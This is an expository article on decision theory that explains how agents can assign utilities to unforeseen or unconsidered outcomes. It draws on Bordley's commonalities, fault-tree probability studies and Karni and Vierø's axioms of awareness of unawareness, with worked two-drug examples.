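# Assigning values to unconsidered outcomes in bounded utility functions

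## What does a utility function say about outcomes that are not on the agent's list?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of one's acts are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each act and takes the act with the highest total. This method requires a utility for every outcome an act might have, and agents seldom have a complete set. A doctor who prescribes a new drug knows that it may work or fail, and may also suspect that it has an effect nobody has seen. Outcomes missing from the agent's list are *unconsidered outcomes*. Economists, philosophers and decision analysts have proposed several ways to assign them a utility, and how much that utility matters depends in part on whether the agent's utilities have a lowest and a highest value.

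The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the parts of the theory through a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. Her *acts* are the things she can do: take it, or leave it at home. The *states* are the facts outside her control that bear on the result, here rain or no rain. The *outcomes*, which many authors call consequences, are what finally results: she ends up dry but encumbered, dry and unencumbered, or wet. Let P(o | A) be the probability of outcome o on the supposition that she chooses act A, and u(o) the utility of o. The expected utility of A is then

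EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · u(o),

with the sum running over all outcomes. Suppose that rain has probability 0.6, and that being wet has utility 0, being dry and encumbered 5, and being dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she ends up encumbered whatever the weather. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take it.

### What the numbers mean

The ranking of the outcomes does not determine the choice by itself. If the walker's utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The choice changes because being encumbered is now only a third of the way from being wet to being free and dry, instead of halfway.

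A *positive affine transformation* multiplies every utility by one positive number a and adds one constant b, so that u(o) becomes a·u(o) + b. Since the probabilities of an act's outcomes sum to one, the expected utility of each act becomes a·EU(A) + b, and the order of the acts stays the same. An agent in Arbital's *Utility function* gives 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. Multiplying all three utilities by 12, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the only information in the numbers is that the difference between vanilla and chocolate is 60% as large as the difference between no ice cream and vanilla. A utility of −2 therefore has no meaning without the utilities of at least two other outcomes on the same scale.

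A *bounded utility function* assigns every outcome a value between a fixed minimum, the *floor*, and a fixed maximum, the *ceiling*. One common reason for having bounds is to stop tiny chances of enormous gains or losses from governing every choice. A bound is mainly a commitment about outcomes that are not on the agent's list, because it keeps their utilities between the floor and the ceiling, however strange they are. It adds little for the listed outcomes, since any finite list already has a worst and a best entry. The numbers chosen for the floor and ceiling are conventional, since an affine transformation can turn them into 0 and 1, but where the familiar outcomes sit between them is a substantive matter. For example, suppose two agents agree about every outcome that either has ever thought of. They still differ if one places a failed treatment at the floor and the other places the floor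 below failure by a hundred times the gap between failure and success.

### The entry for everything else

The walker's three outcomes form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must occur. A list with a gap is not a partition, but adding the entry "none of the above" makes it one. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) calls this entry x and treats it as an abstract consequence, the negation of everything on the list. It may stand for one unknown consequence, several, infinitely many, or none, and the agent cannot know beforehand which. This x is the *catch-all outcome*, and the utility the agent assigns to it is the *default value*, u(x).

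An earlier paper, Bordley's *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (1993), also requires such a value. It divides the evaluation of decisions into five steps. The decision maker lists the events he foresees, adds an entry for the unforeseen if something unforeseen might occur, assigns the entries probabilities that total one, assesses the utility of each decision given each foreseen event, and then assesses the utility of each decision given the unforeseen event. Bordley's extra entry is an event, and so a state of the world, whereas Karni and Vierø's is an outcome. In both models, expected utility cannot be calculated until someone supplies a utility for the extra entry.

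Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that an agent can understand an entry that covers everything else. They argue that she would need access to a universal set of possibilities to grasp "all the other ways the world might be", so that she could subtract the ones she can articulate, and some members of that set are by assumption beyond her. They propose instead a "subjective catch-all", which stands only for the possibilities that she cannot specify but thinks she may have left out. Such abstract thoughts are common. For example, someone deciding whether to drive or cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a particular one. An agent can give this more limited catch-all a probability and a utility, and x is best understood in the same way.

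The modest reading also means that not every agent has an x. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. Locals start breeding cobras to collect it, many of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor has not listed this outcome and does not suspect that his list is incomplete. In the paper's model, an agent like him gives probability zero to anything he could not explain, so such surprises do not affect his current choices, however much they may change his beliefs later. A default value is useful only to an agent with *awareness of unawareness*, the belief that one's list of outcomes may be incomplete.

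### Overlooked, indescribable or nonexistent

An outcome can lack a utility of its own because the agent overlooked it, even though she had the concepts to consider it. Steele and Stefánsson mention a person who reasons impeccably about careers but forgets to think about health. Some overlooking is unavoidable. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions would have to store 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than a quadrillion. But if the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, and the value of a combination is the sum of separate values for its parts, 40 stored numbers are enough to yield a utility for every combination. Such an agent implicitly has a value for an outcome it has never considered, as long as the outcome is a new arrangement of familiar features, but it has not had occasion to work that value out.

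Adding stored values does not work when the agent cannot yet describe the outcome at all, because the outcome has a feature for which no value was stored. Karni and Vierø give HIV and the structure of DNA as examples of discoveries that people beforehand could not have imagined or had no language for. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, early industrialists could not have counted a global greenhouse effect among the results of their factories.

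It is also possible that x refers to no outcome at all, because the new drug may have no effects beyond the known ones. The agent can account for this in the probability of x without changing its utility. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that the drug has some undiscovered effect, and a one in five chance that a given patient would suffer it if it exists, then x has probability 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 for that patient. If she were certain that no such effect exists, the probability would be zero, and any finite u(x) would contribute nothing to the expected utility.

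These cases look much alike to the agent. Steele and Stefánsson say that, for the purposes of decision making, the distinction between missing concepts and absent-mindedness is far from sharp, and Karni and Vierø apply the same formal treatment to consequences that an agent knows about but has neglected in the current decision. The remedies differ, though. An agent may find an overlooked outcome by spending more time with a checklist, but it can't describe an indescribable one until a discovery is made, and no search will find an outcome that does not exist.

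### Why the default value need not be the worst one

The definition of x does not require u(x) to be at the lower bound, though that may seem the safe choice. Karni and Vierø derive u(x) from the agent's preferences. In their theory, it expresses the agent's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear, excitement or indifference. If two agents are otherwise alike, the one with the higher u(x) is more hopeful about what may turn up. People sometimes seek x out. Steele and Stefánsson observe that part of the appeal of a film festival is the chance of coming across a genre one did not know existed.

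Steele and Stefánsson think an agent can draw on more than a taste or distaste for surprise. They consider a policy-maker who must decide whether to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She cannot say what the unforeseen effects would be, but she may judge their utility to be negative because the unforeseen results of earlier large technological changes have been disruptive. This view is more useful to anyone who must defend a number to others, because they can dispute a track record in a way they can't dispute a mood. A track record can also support a low default value without supporting the lowest.

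Arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If x covers many possible outcomes, and u(x) is their average utility, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each kind is, then u(x) equals the floor only if she is certain that the outcome will be the worst possible. Hardly anyone believes that about a new drug. An agent may still set u(x) at the floor as a precaution, but she should not mistake that policy for an estimate.

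### Two drugs

Karni and Vierø illustrate their theory with two medications for the same complaint. One has been in use for some time without showing side effects. The other is newly approved and did better in tests, but it may have long-term effects that nobody will know about for years. Karni and Vierø give no numbers, so the ones below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0.

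| | Success (utility 1) | Failure (utility 0) | Unconsidered effect x | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| New drug | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 + 0.05u(x) |

Outcomes are mutually exclusive, so a patient whom the new drug cures but also harms in some unforeseen way counts as x, not as a success. The agent is indifferent between the drugs when 0.80 + 0.05u(x) = 0.70, which gives u(x) = −2. She should prefer the new drug if u(x) is above −2 and the old one if it is below. The unconsidered effect therefore changes her choice only if it is worse than a failed treatment by more than twice the difference in utility between success and failure. An agent who regards x as another way of failing sets u(x) = 0 and takes the new drug, because its expected utility is 0.80 and the old drug's is 0.70. At u(x) = −1 the new drug's expected utility is 0.75 and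 she still takes it, but at u(x) = −10 it is 0.30 and she refuses it.

If she leaves x out and compares the drugs on the known outcomes, she still implicitly assigns x a value, which depends on how she leaves it out. If she drops x and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, the new drug scores 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. This is the same as setting u(x) to about 0.84, close to a full success. If she deletes the term without rescaling, the new drug scores 0.80, as if x were a failure. This second method is unreliable because its result depends on where the zero of the scale lies. Suppose she adds 10 to the listed utilities, so that success is worth 11 and failure 10. The old drug now scores 0.70 × 11 + 0.30 × 10 = 10.7 and the new one 0.80 × 11 + 0.15 × 10 = 10.3, so her preference reverses although nothing about the drugs or the patient has changed. The missing term still counts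 as zero, which is now ten units below failure. An affine transformation is harmless only if it is applied to every outcome, including x. After the addition of 10, the break-even value for x is 8, and an agent who left her stored default at −2 would unknowingly be rating x ten units lower relative to the other outcomes.

The example does not establish who should choose u(x), or what would be a good reason for choosing −1 rather than −3 when nobody can inspect the outcome being valued. The doctor, the patient and the agency that licenses the drug may all accept the probabilities in the table and still disagree about u(x), which determines which drug to choose. The value of u(x) can be no lower than the agent's floor. An agent whose floor is 0 will choose the new drug whatever value she gives x. An agent whose floor is −100, and who gives x that value out of caution, will value the new drug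 at 0.80 − 5 = −4.20 and refuse it because of an effect that may not exist.

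## When does one fixed value for everything unforeseen leave the choice unchanged?

The default value determines the choice between the two drugs in the last example because only the new one can have an unconsidered effect. If both drugs had the same chance of such an effect, and the effect would be equally bad with either, the doctor could choose correctly without assigning a value to u(x). Decision analysts commonly rely on an assumption of this sort, which Bordley calls Assumption 0, that every decision has the same utility u₀ if something unforeseen happens.

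Let q be the probability that something unforeseen happens, and u(d | E) the utility of decision d given the foreseen event E. Then

EU(d) = Σ P(E) · u(d | E) + q · u₀,

with the sum running over the foreseen events. Subtracting q · u₀ from every total and dividing by 1 − q is a positive affine transformation of the totals, so the order of the decisions stays the same. The division turns each P(E) into P(E)/(1 − q), the probability of E given that something foreseen happens. An agent who accepts Assumption 0 can therefore work with these conditional probabilities, which sum to one, and needs no estimate of q or u₀.

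### Equal chances of the unknown

Bordley's unforeseen event has one probability whatever the agent decides, but the probability of a catch-all outcome can depend on the act. Suppose that act 1 leads to something unforeseen with probability q₁ and act 2 with probability q₂, and let E₁ and E₂ be their expected utilities given that nothing unforeseen happens. The difference between the two acts is

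EU(1) − EU(2) = (1 − q₁)E₁ − (1 − q₂)E₂ + (q₁ − q₂)u₀.

If both probabilities equal q, the last term is zero and the rest is (1 − q)(E₁ − E₂). Unforeseen outcomes then narrow the gap between the acts but cannot reverse their ranking. If the probabilities differ, u₀ affects the comparison, with a weight equal to the difference between the probabilities.

Suppose each drug has a 0.05 chance of an unforeseen effect. Among patients who don't have one, the old drug succeeds with probability 0.70 and the new one with probability 0.80. As before, success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug's expected utility is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05u₀ = 0.665 + 0.05u₀, and the new drug's is 0.76 + 0.05u₀, which is higher by 0.095 whatever u₀ is. If the patient could also go untreated, with no chance of an unforeseen effect, u₀ would matter to whether to treat at all, but not to which drug to use.

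The two drugs' chances of an unforeseen effect need not be exactly equal. In the table below, the new drug's chance stays at 0.05 while the old drug's varies.

| Old drug's chance of an unforeseen effect | New drug's lead | u₀ at which the drugs tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | none |
| 0.049 | 0.0943 + 0.001u₀ | −94.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.088 + 0.01u₀ | −8.8 |
| 0 | 0.06 + 0.05u₀ | −1.2 |

An agent whose utility can't fall below −50 can treat a 0.049 and a 0.05 probability of an unforeseen outcome as equal, because no value she could assign to that outcome would change her choice. She can't treat 0.04 and 0.05 as equal, because some values would change it.

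Near-equal chances of an unforeseen outcome are plausible when people know both acts equally well, as with two drugs that doctors have prescribed for decades. They are less plausible when one act is new. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) mentions the insecticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered the side effects that later damaged its reputation. Someone choosing between DDT and an older method of pest control would have needed a value for u₀.

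### Why Bordley gives up Assumption 0

Cancellation also requires the unforeseen to be equally bad under every act. The original two-drug example doesn't meet this condition when described in Bordley's terms. The event "the new drug would have an unforeseen effect on this patient" has probability 0.05 whichever drug the doctor prescribes. If she prescribes the old drug, the event does the patient no harm, and the expected utility remains 0.70. If she prescribes the new drug, the utility in that event is u(x). The drugs now differ in their utilities rather than in the event's probability, so u(x) matters as much as it did before.

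Bordley's own, more general objection is that the utility of a decision given an event often depends on a few characteristics of that event. An unforeseen event may match one foreseen event on almost all of these characteristics and resemble no other. Each decision will then probably have about the same utility under both events, so decisions that differ in utility under the foreseen event will also differ under the unforeseen one.

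Slovic and colleagues cite an accident that fits this argument. At the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. An engineer might have planned for a loss of cooling without ever thinking that such a fire could cause it. A reactor with separated cables would have fared much better in the same fire, so no single u₀ could be right for both designs.

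Assumption 0 can be false without changing the choice. Suppose the two drugs each have a 0.05 chance of an unforeseen effect, and that effect is worse with the new drug than with the old. The new drug loses its advantage of 0.095 only if the difference in value between the two effects is greater than 0.095/0.05 = 1.9, almost twice the gap between success and failure. When q is small, the choice stays the same as long as the acts differ enough in value on the foreseen events. When the acts are close on those events, or the unforeseen is likely, the agent needs a better assumption.

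### Borrowing a utility from similar events

Bordley proposes that the agent base an unforeseen event's utility on the utilities of the foreseen events it most resembles. The agent first ranks the characteristics by importance, meaning how much utility can vary, across her decisions, when one characteristic changes and the others stay fixed. Then she looks for foreseen events that match the unforeseen one on every characteristic. If there are none, she drops the least important characteristic and looks again, repeating this until she finds a match or runs out of characteristics. For each decision, she assigns the unforeseen event the average utility of the matching events.

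Bordley illustrates the matching with codes that list characteristics from most to least important, so (1,1,0) means that an event has the first two and lacks the third. Suppose the foreseen events are (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the unforeseen one is (1,0,0). No foreseen event's code begins with 1,0, but two begin with 1, so the unforeseen event takes the average utility of those two, (1,1,1) and (1,1,0).

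The medical interpretation and the numbers in the next table are invented. The characteristics, in order of importance, are whether the infection is a resistant strain, whether the patient's kidneys are healthy, and whether treatment starts early.

| Event | Probability | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1): resistant strain, healthy kidneys, early start | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| (1,1,0): resistant strain, healthy kidneys, late start | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
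| (0,0,1): ordinary strain, damaged kidneys, early start | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unforeseen, such as (1,0,0) | 0.2 | 0.8 (borrowed) | 0.5 (borrowed) |

The doctor needs only the probability, here 0.2, of an event off her list whose closest matches are the two resistant-strain events. She does not have to picture that event in advance. Under Assumption 0 she would ignore the last row and rescale the others, which gives the new drug 0.55 and the old one about 0.59. With the borrowed utilities the new drug scores 0.60 and the old one 0.57, so her choice changes from the old drug to the new one.

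She can reach the same totals without a fourth row. The borrowed utility is an average over two events, so she may divide the 0.2 equally between them and weight the three foreseen events by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In general, let m(A) be the probability of everything whose matching set is A, counting each foreseen event as its own match, and let |A| be the number of foreseen events in A. The weight of a foreseen event E is

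Cᴺ(E) = Σ m(A)/|A|,

summed over all sets A that contain E. Bordley calls these weights *normalised commonalities*. The name comes from Shafer's theory of evidence, in which a person can give weight to a set of events without dividing it among the members. Shafer's own commonality for an event is the sum of the undivided weights of all sets that contain it. In the example this gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 because the 0.2 counts twice. Dividing by the size of the set brings the total back to one. The weight of (1,1,1), which is 0.4, lies between the 0.3 that belongs to that event alone and the 0.5 that belongs to all sets containing it. Bordley shows that such limits, Shafer's lower and upper probabilities, hold for any set of foreseen events.

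Someone who saw only the three weights might think the doctor was overestimating the resistant strain. Bordley suggests that some apparent errors in human probability judgements may arise because people who are aware of the unforeseen inflate the probability of foreseen events with similar consequences. He keeps Assumption 0 only for events that match nothing on the list, even on the most important characteristic. These events again have the same utility under every decision, so the agent can drop them, and his method never requires a number for u₀.

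The method requires a correct ranking of the characteristics, which the foreseen events may not provide. In the table, resistant strains always come with healthy kidneys and the ordinary strain with damaged ones, so the doctor can't tell from the listed utilities whether the new drug does badly in the third row because of the strain or because of the kidneys. If kidneys matter more, she should put them first. The unforeseen patient then has the code (0,1,0), his only match is the patient with damaged kidneys, and the borrowed utilities are 0.1 for the new drug and 0.7 for the old. The totals become 0.46 for the new drug and 0.61 for the old, so the old drug is the better choice. To settle the order by Bordley's measure of importance, she would have to change the strain while keeping the kidneys the same. Those combinations are not on her list, and their utilities are what she was trying to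 find, so she has to know something about kidneys from another source.

Bordley admits that inferring utility from shared characteristics has obvious counterexamples, but defends it as a rule of thumb. Like the robot's stored values, the rule suits new combinations of familiar characteristics, not events with a characteristic nobody has thought of.

### Refusing both sides of a bet

Bordley also draws a conclusion about betting. Many philosophers and statisticians defend the laws of probability with *Dutch book arguments*. These show that if an agent will take either side of any bet at the odds she considers fair, and those odds break the laws of probability, an opponent can sell her a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens.

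A stranger offers an agent a bet on a coin toss, and she may choose heads or tails. She wins 1.05 units of utility if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. If she considers only the foreseen events, each side is worth 0.5 × 1.05 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.025, and she should accept. But suppose she gives probability 0.05 to some unforeseen event in which she loses 1 if she has bet and nothing if she has declined. Heads and tails now have probability 0.475 each, and either bet is worth 0.475 × 1.05 − 0.475 − 0.05, or about −0.026, so she refuses both. Bordley recalls examples from his earlier work with Hazen in which a decision maker offered a lottery that seems too good to be true feels there must be a catch.

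Bordley concludes that Dutch book arguments do not apply when unforeseen events are possible, because a rational agent may refuse to bet on a proposition and also refuse to bet against it. He thinks this refutes only Assumption 0, not Bayesian theory. The coin example supports his view, since the agent's three probabilities sum to one and she maximises expected utility throughout. But her probabilities cannot be inferred from the bets she will accept, because an observer who saw her refuse both sides would learn little about how likely she thinks heads is.

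### How much probability people leave for "all other problems"

When acts differ in their exposure to the unforeseen, the agent has to estimate how likely unforeseen outcomes are. An experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), reported in *Fault Trees*, suggests that people underestimate this probability. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories, to show the reasons why a car fails to start.

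One group of 93 college students saw a full diagram with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw diagrams with only three of the named branches, plus the branch for all other problems. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch.

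Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. If a group whose diagram lacked those three branches judged cars the same way, it should have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but it attributed only 14.0%. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full diagram attributed 6.0% to "other".

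| Participants and missing branches | Number | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match the full diagram | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 0.140 | 0.468 | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 0.227 | 0.611 | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 0.215 | 0.441 | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the last column, calculated from their figures, shows that the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing share as the students with the same diagram, though these groups are small. A second study gave the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought it less likely overall that a car would fail to start.

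How much this error matters depends on Assumption 0. The students whose diagram omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches divided the failures they assigned to battery, fuel and engine in the proportions 50%, 36% and 14%. To the nearest whole number, the students with the full diagram gave the same proportions for those three branches. The first group therefore had the right conditional probabilities even though they had misjudged "other" badly, and an agent needs only those probabilities if the unforeseen cancels out. In the other student group, the proportions shifted, mainly towards ignition.

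If the unforeseen does not cancel, underestimating q can change the choice. In the last row of the earlier table, only the new drug can have an unforeseen effect. If u₀ is −3 and q is correctly set at 0.05, the new drug's expected utility is 0.09 lower than the old one's. An agent who underestimates q as severely as the first student group did would put it at about 0.015. She would then calculate that the new drug's expected utility is 0.043 higher, and prescribe it.

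Bordley cites the 1978 study as evidence that many real problems involve events the decision maker did not foresee, but it is only indirect evidence. The researchers removed familiar causes, such as a flat battery, from a diagram and compared one group's answers with another's, not with repair records. The results show that people neglect causes missing from the list in front of them. Nobody can run the same test with causes that no one has yet imagined, because nobody could draw the full diagram needed for comparison.

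Later researchers confirmed the effect but disagreed about its cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: participants might not think of the omitted causes, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might assume that a credible diagram would include everything important. Russo and Kolzow found strong support for the first explanation, some for the second, and none for the third.

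*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies suggesting that these explanations are incomplete. According to the paper, people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. "Other" would start at about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, both well below the 46.8% that the first student group needed. If this is right, an agent's estimate of q depends partly on how finely she has divided the foreseen events, and she could raise it just by merging two of them. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

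Trying to think of more possibilities may not help. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to think of fewer. They found the longer task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. In further experiments, it was mainly people who knew little about the subject who relied on ease in this way, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

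## How can preferences reveal a value for an outcome nobody can describe?

If some of an agent's acts are more likely than others to lead to an unforeseen outcome x, the agent needs a utility for x as well as a probability. Economists usually infer utilities from choices. To learn how much a patient values a partial recovery, they might ask how likely a full recovery would have to be for him to give up the partial one and risk failure. They can't offer him x directly, because nobody can describe it. Karni and Vierø solve this problem with a promise that has to be kept only if someone discovers something new.

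### Nine states for two drugs

Karni and Vierø build the states from the acts and the known outcomes, whereas most decision models start from a given list of states. Suppose the acts are the old and the new drug, and the known outcomes are success and failure. Adding x makes three possible results for each drug. A state specifies the result of both drugs for the patient, so there are 3² = 9 states. With k acts and n known outcomes, there are (n + 1)ᵏ states. The probabilities below are invented and match those of the earlier two-drug example.

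| State | Old drug | New drug | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | success | success | 0.56 |
| s2 | failure | success | 0.24 |
| s3 | success | failure | 0.105 |
| s4 | failure | failure | 0.045 |
| s5 | x | success | 0 |
| s6 | x | failure | 0 |
| s7 | success | x | 0.035 |
| s8 | failure | x | 0.015 |
| s9 | x | x | 0 |

The agent can describe s1 to s4 completely. In the other five states, the discovery states, at least one drug does something not on her list.

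She then considers bets, which assign a prize to every state. A bet may assign success or failure to any state, but it may assign x only to a discovery state. In s7, for example, the new drug has produced a new effect, so a promise to deliver "whatever new effect turns up" has definite content and can be kept. In s1 nothing new has turned up, so nobody could say what the winner of such a bet was owed. The drugs satisfy the restriction, because each yields x only in discovery states.

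No bet pays x in every state, so Karni and Vierø don't simply add x to the outcomes of a standard model. In such a model, the agent would have to rank "x for certain" against everything else, even though x may not exist. The states are also given in advance, so the model can't represent her beliefs about future discoveries or how those beliefs change after a discovery.

Some of the bets remain hard to settle in practice. To tell s7 from s8, someone must know how a patient who took the new drug would have done on the old one. But the same is true of s1 and s2, so the difficulty comes from building states out of acts, not from adding x.

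### From seven axioms to a number

The agent ranks lotteries over bets, such as a coin toss that decides which of two bets she holds. Karni and Vierø assume her preferences have seven properties.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A.1 Preorder | She never strictly prefers each of two lotteries to the other. If she prefers one lottery to another, any third is worse than the first or better than the second. |
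| A.2 Archimedean | If she prefers a to b and b to c, some mixture of a and c is better than b, and some other mixture is worse. |
| A.3 Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. |
| A.4 Extended indifference | She cares only about the chance of each prize in each state, not about how the lottery produces those chances. |
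| A.5 Monotonicity | Changing the prize in one state she thinks possible is an improvement exactly when the new prize would be better in all states or, if the state is a discovery state, in all discovery states. |
| A.6 Nontriviality | She is not indifferent between all lotteries. |
| A.7 Separability | Her ranking of prizes for the discovery states does not depend on what her bet pays in the other states. |

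Their Theorem 1 states that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if she ranks bets by expected utility,

EU(f) = Σ π(s) · u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the prize that bet f pays in state s, and the sum runs over all states. For a lottery over bets, she averages their expected utilities. Her choices determine the probabilities π(s) uniquely, and they determine the utilities, including u(x), up to a positive affine transformation.

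The proof also gives a way to measure u(x). We assign success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, keep the prizes in s1 to s4 fixed, and ask the agent only what she would like to receive if someone makes a discovery. Which question determines u(x) depends on where she ranks x.

| Her ranking of x | She is indifferent, in the discovery states, between | u(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than success | success, and a chance α of x with failure otherwise | 1/α |
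| Between the two | x, and a chance α of success with failure otherwise | α |
| Worse than failure | failure, and a chance α of success with x otherwise | −α/(1 − α) |

In the two-drug example, the choice depended on whether u(x) was above or below −2. An agent's u(x) is −2 if she needs at least a two-thirds chance of success before she would exchange a certain failure for a gamble between success and the unknown effect. If she needs at least a 90% chance, her u(x) is −9.

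The axioms allow u(x) to lie above the utility of the best known outcome or below that of the worst. A.2 rules out an infinitely bad x, since some chance of success below certainty must be enough to compensate for it, but a required chance of 99% already gives u(x) = −99. An agent with such preferences cannot have the utility of failure as the lower bound of her utility function. The axioms also don't require x to be better or worse than every known outcome. Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with one by Grant and Quiggin, in which an unforeseen outcome is always better or always worse than every known one, and every act that could lead to an unfavourable surprise ranks below every act that could not.

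The number also doesn't depend on x existing. An agent can value a promise that never comes due, just as a homeowner can value fire insurance even if her house never burns down. But the agent must think that at least one discovery state is possible, or any value of u(x) will be compatible with her choices.

### One value for every act

From the first six axioms Karni and Vierø derive only a weaker result, in which u(x) may depend on the rest of the bet. An agent might require a two-thirds chance of success when her bet pays success in s1 to s4, and a 90% chance when it pays failure there. Her u(x) would be −2 for one bet and −9 for the other, and the doctor could not calculate with a single default value. Separability excludes this. If the agent is indifferent between failure and a given mixture of success and x in the discovery states, she must stay indifferent whatever her bet pays elsewhere.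 The same α then gives the same u(x) for every act. (In s9, where both drugs have unknown effects, the two effects also share that value, though Vierø has since studied a setting with different unknowns.)

A patient might object that an unknown effect is worse when he could otherwise have counted on a cure, because it would disappoint him more. He would violate A.7 unless he treated the disappointment as part of the outcome.

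Karni and Vierø say that independence does not imply separability, because no bet can pay x in a fully describable state. But independence and A.4 together do imply it. Write (success, x) for a bet that pays success in s1 to s4 and x in the discovery states, and suppose the agent prefers (success, failure) to (success, x). Consider two coin tosses:

- The first gives her (success, failure) or (failure, x).
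- The second gives her (success, x) or (failure, failure).

Both tosses give success and failure equal chances in s1 to s4, and failure and x equal chances in the discovery states, so by A.4 she is indifferent between them. She prefers (success, failure) to (success, x), so by independence she prefers the first toss to a third toss between (success, x) and (failure, x). She must therefore prefer the second toss to the third as well. These differ only in that the second contains (failure, failure) where the third contains (failure, x), so by independence she prefers (failure, failure). She therefore prefers failure to x in the discovery states whether the prize in s1 to s4 is success or failure, and the same argument works for any two prizes. The patient who fears x more when a cure is at stake must therefore also reject independence, or else care how a lottery produces its chances.

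### The two drugs, state by state

With the probabilities in the first table, the old drug succeeds in s1, s3 and s7, for a total of 0.70. The new one succeeds in s1 and s2, for 0.80, and has an unknown effect in s7 and s8, for 0.05. The totals are the same as before, but the states show where the difference comes from. The new drug gains 0.24 in s2, where only it succeeds, and loses 0.105 in s3, where only the old drug does. In s7 it replaces a success with x, and in s8 a failure. Its lead is

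0.24 − 0.105 + 0.035(u(x) − 1) + 0.015u(x) = 0.10 + 0.05u(x),

which is zero at u(x) = −2.

Karni and Vierø's earlier theory, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), does not include x. An agent in that theory believes her list of outcomes is complete, so she considers only s1 to s4. If she keeps their relative probabilities, she takes the new drug, like the earlier agent who dropped x and rescaled. An agent with the same relative probabilities who is aware of x and sets u(x) at −3 values the new drug at only 0.65, so she takes the old one, which is worth 0.70.

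In Karni and Vierø's own comparison, the preference reverses in the opposite direction because they consider an agent who finds the unknown exciting. Suppose that s2 has probability 0.15, s3 0.16 and s8 0.02, and that x is as good as success. Without x, the agent chooses the old drug, since s3 is more likely than s2. With x, the new drug leads by 0.15 − 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.01, because in s8 it leads to x instead of failure.

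The same comparison suggests a way to detect whether someone is aware of her unawareness. An observer offers her two bets. The bet on the old drug gives a success in s1 and s3, where the old drug works and nothing new turns up, and the bet on the new drug gives a success in s1 and s2, where the new drug works. Both give a failure otherwise, and neither description mentions discoveries. With the probabilities in the table, the bet on the new drug is worth 0.80 and the bet on the old one 0.665. If she thought success and failure were the only possible outcomes, each bet would be equivalent to the corresponding drug, and she would take the drug she had bet on. An agent with u(x) = −3 bets on the new drug but takes the old one, so the observer can conclude that she thinks some other outcome is possible.

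### When a new outcome turns up

Suppose a patient on the new drug develops liver damage, which nobody had listed as a possible outcome. Liver damage becomes the third known outcome, and x shrinks to x₁, which means "neither success, failure, nor liver damage". There are now 4² = 16 states. The first four remain as they were, s5 to s8 each split in two, and s9 splits into four. Nine states are now fully describable, and the other seven are discovery states. Although there were only five discovery states before, the agent need not think further discoveries have become more likely.

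Three more axioms connect her preferences before and after the discovery. The first, *invariant risk preferences*, requires her to rank lotteries over the old known outcomes as she did before. The other two require, roughly, that her preferences stay the same among bets that differ only on the old describable states, and among bets that differ only on the old discovery states and ignore the new distinctions. Relative probabilities within each group therefore stay the same. If s1 was 7/3 times as likely as s2, it still is. Likewise, the states that s7 split into and the states that s8 split into have total probabilities in the old ratio of 7 to 3.

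Karni and Vierø call this *reverse Bayesianism*. In ordinary Bayesian updating, an agent deletes the states that new evidence has ruled out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism she adds states, and if the old describable states lose probability, they lose it in proportion.

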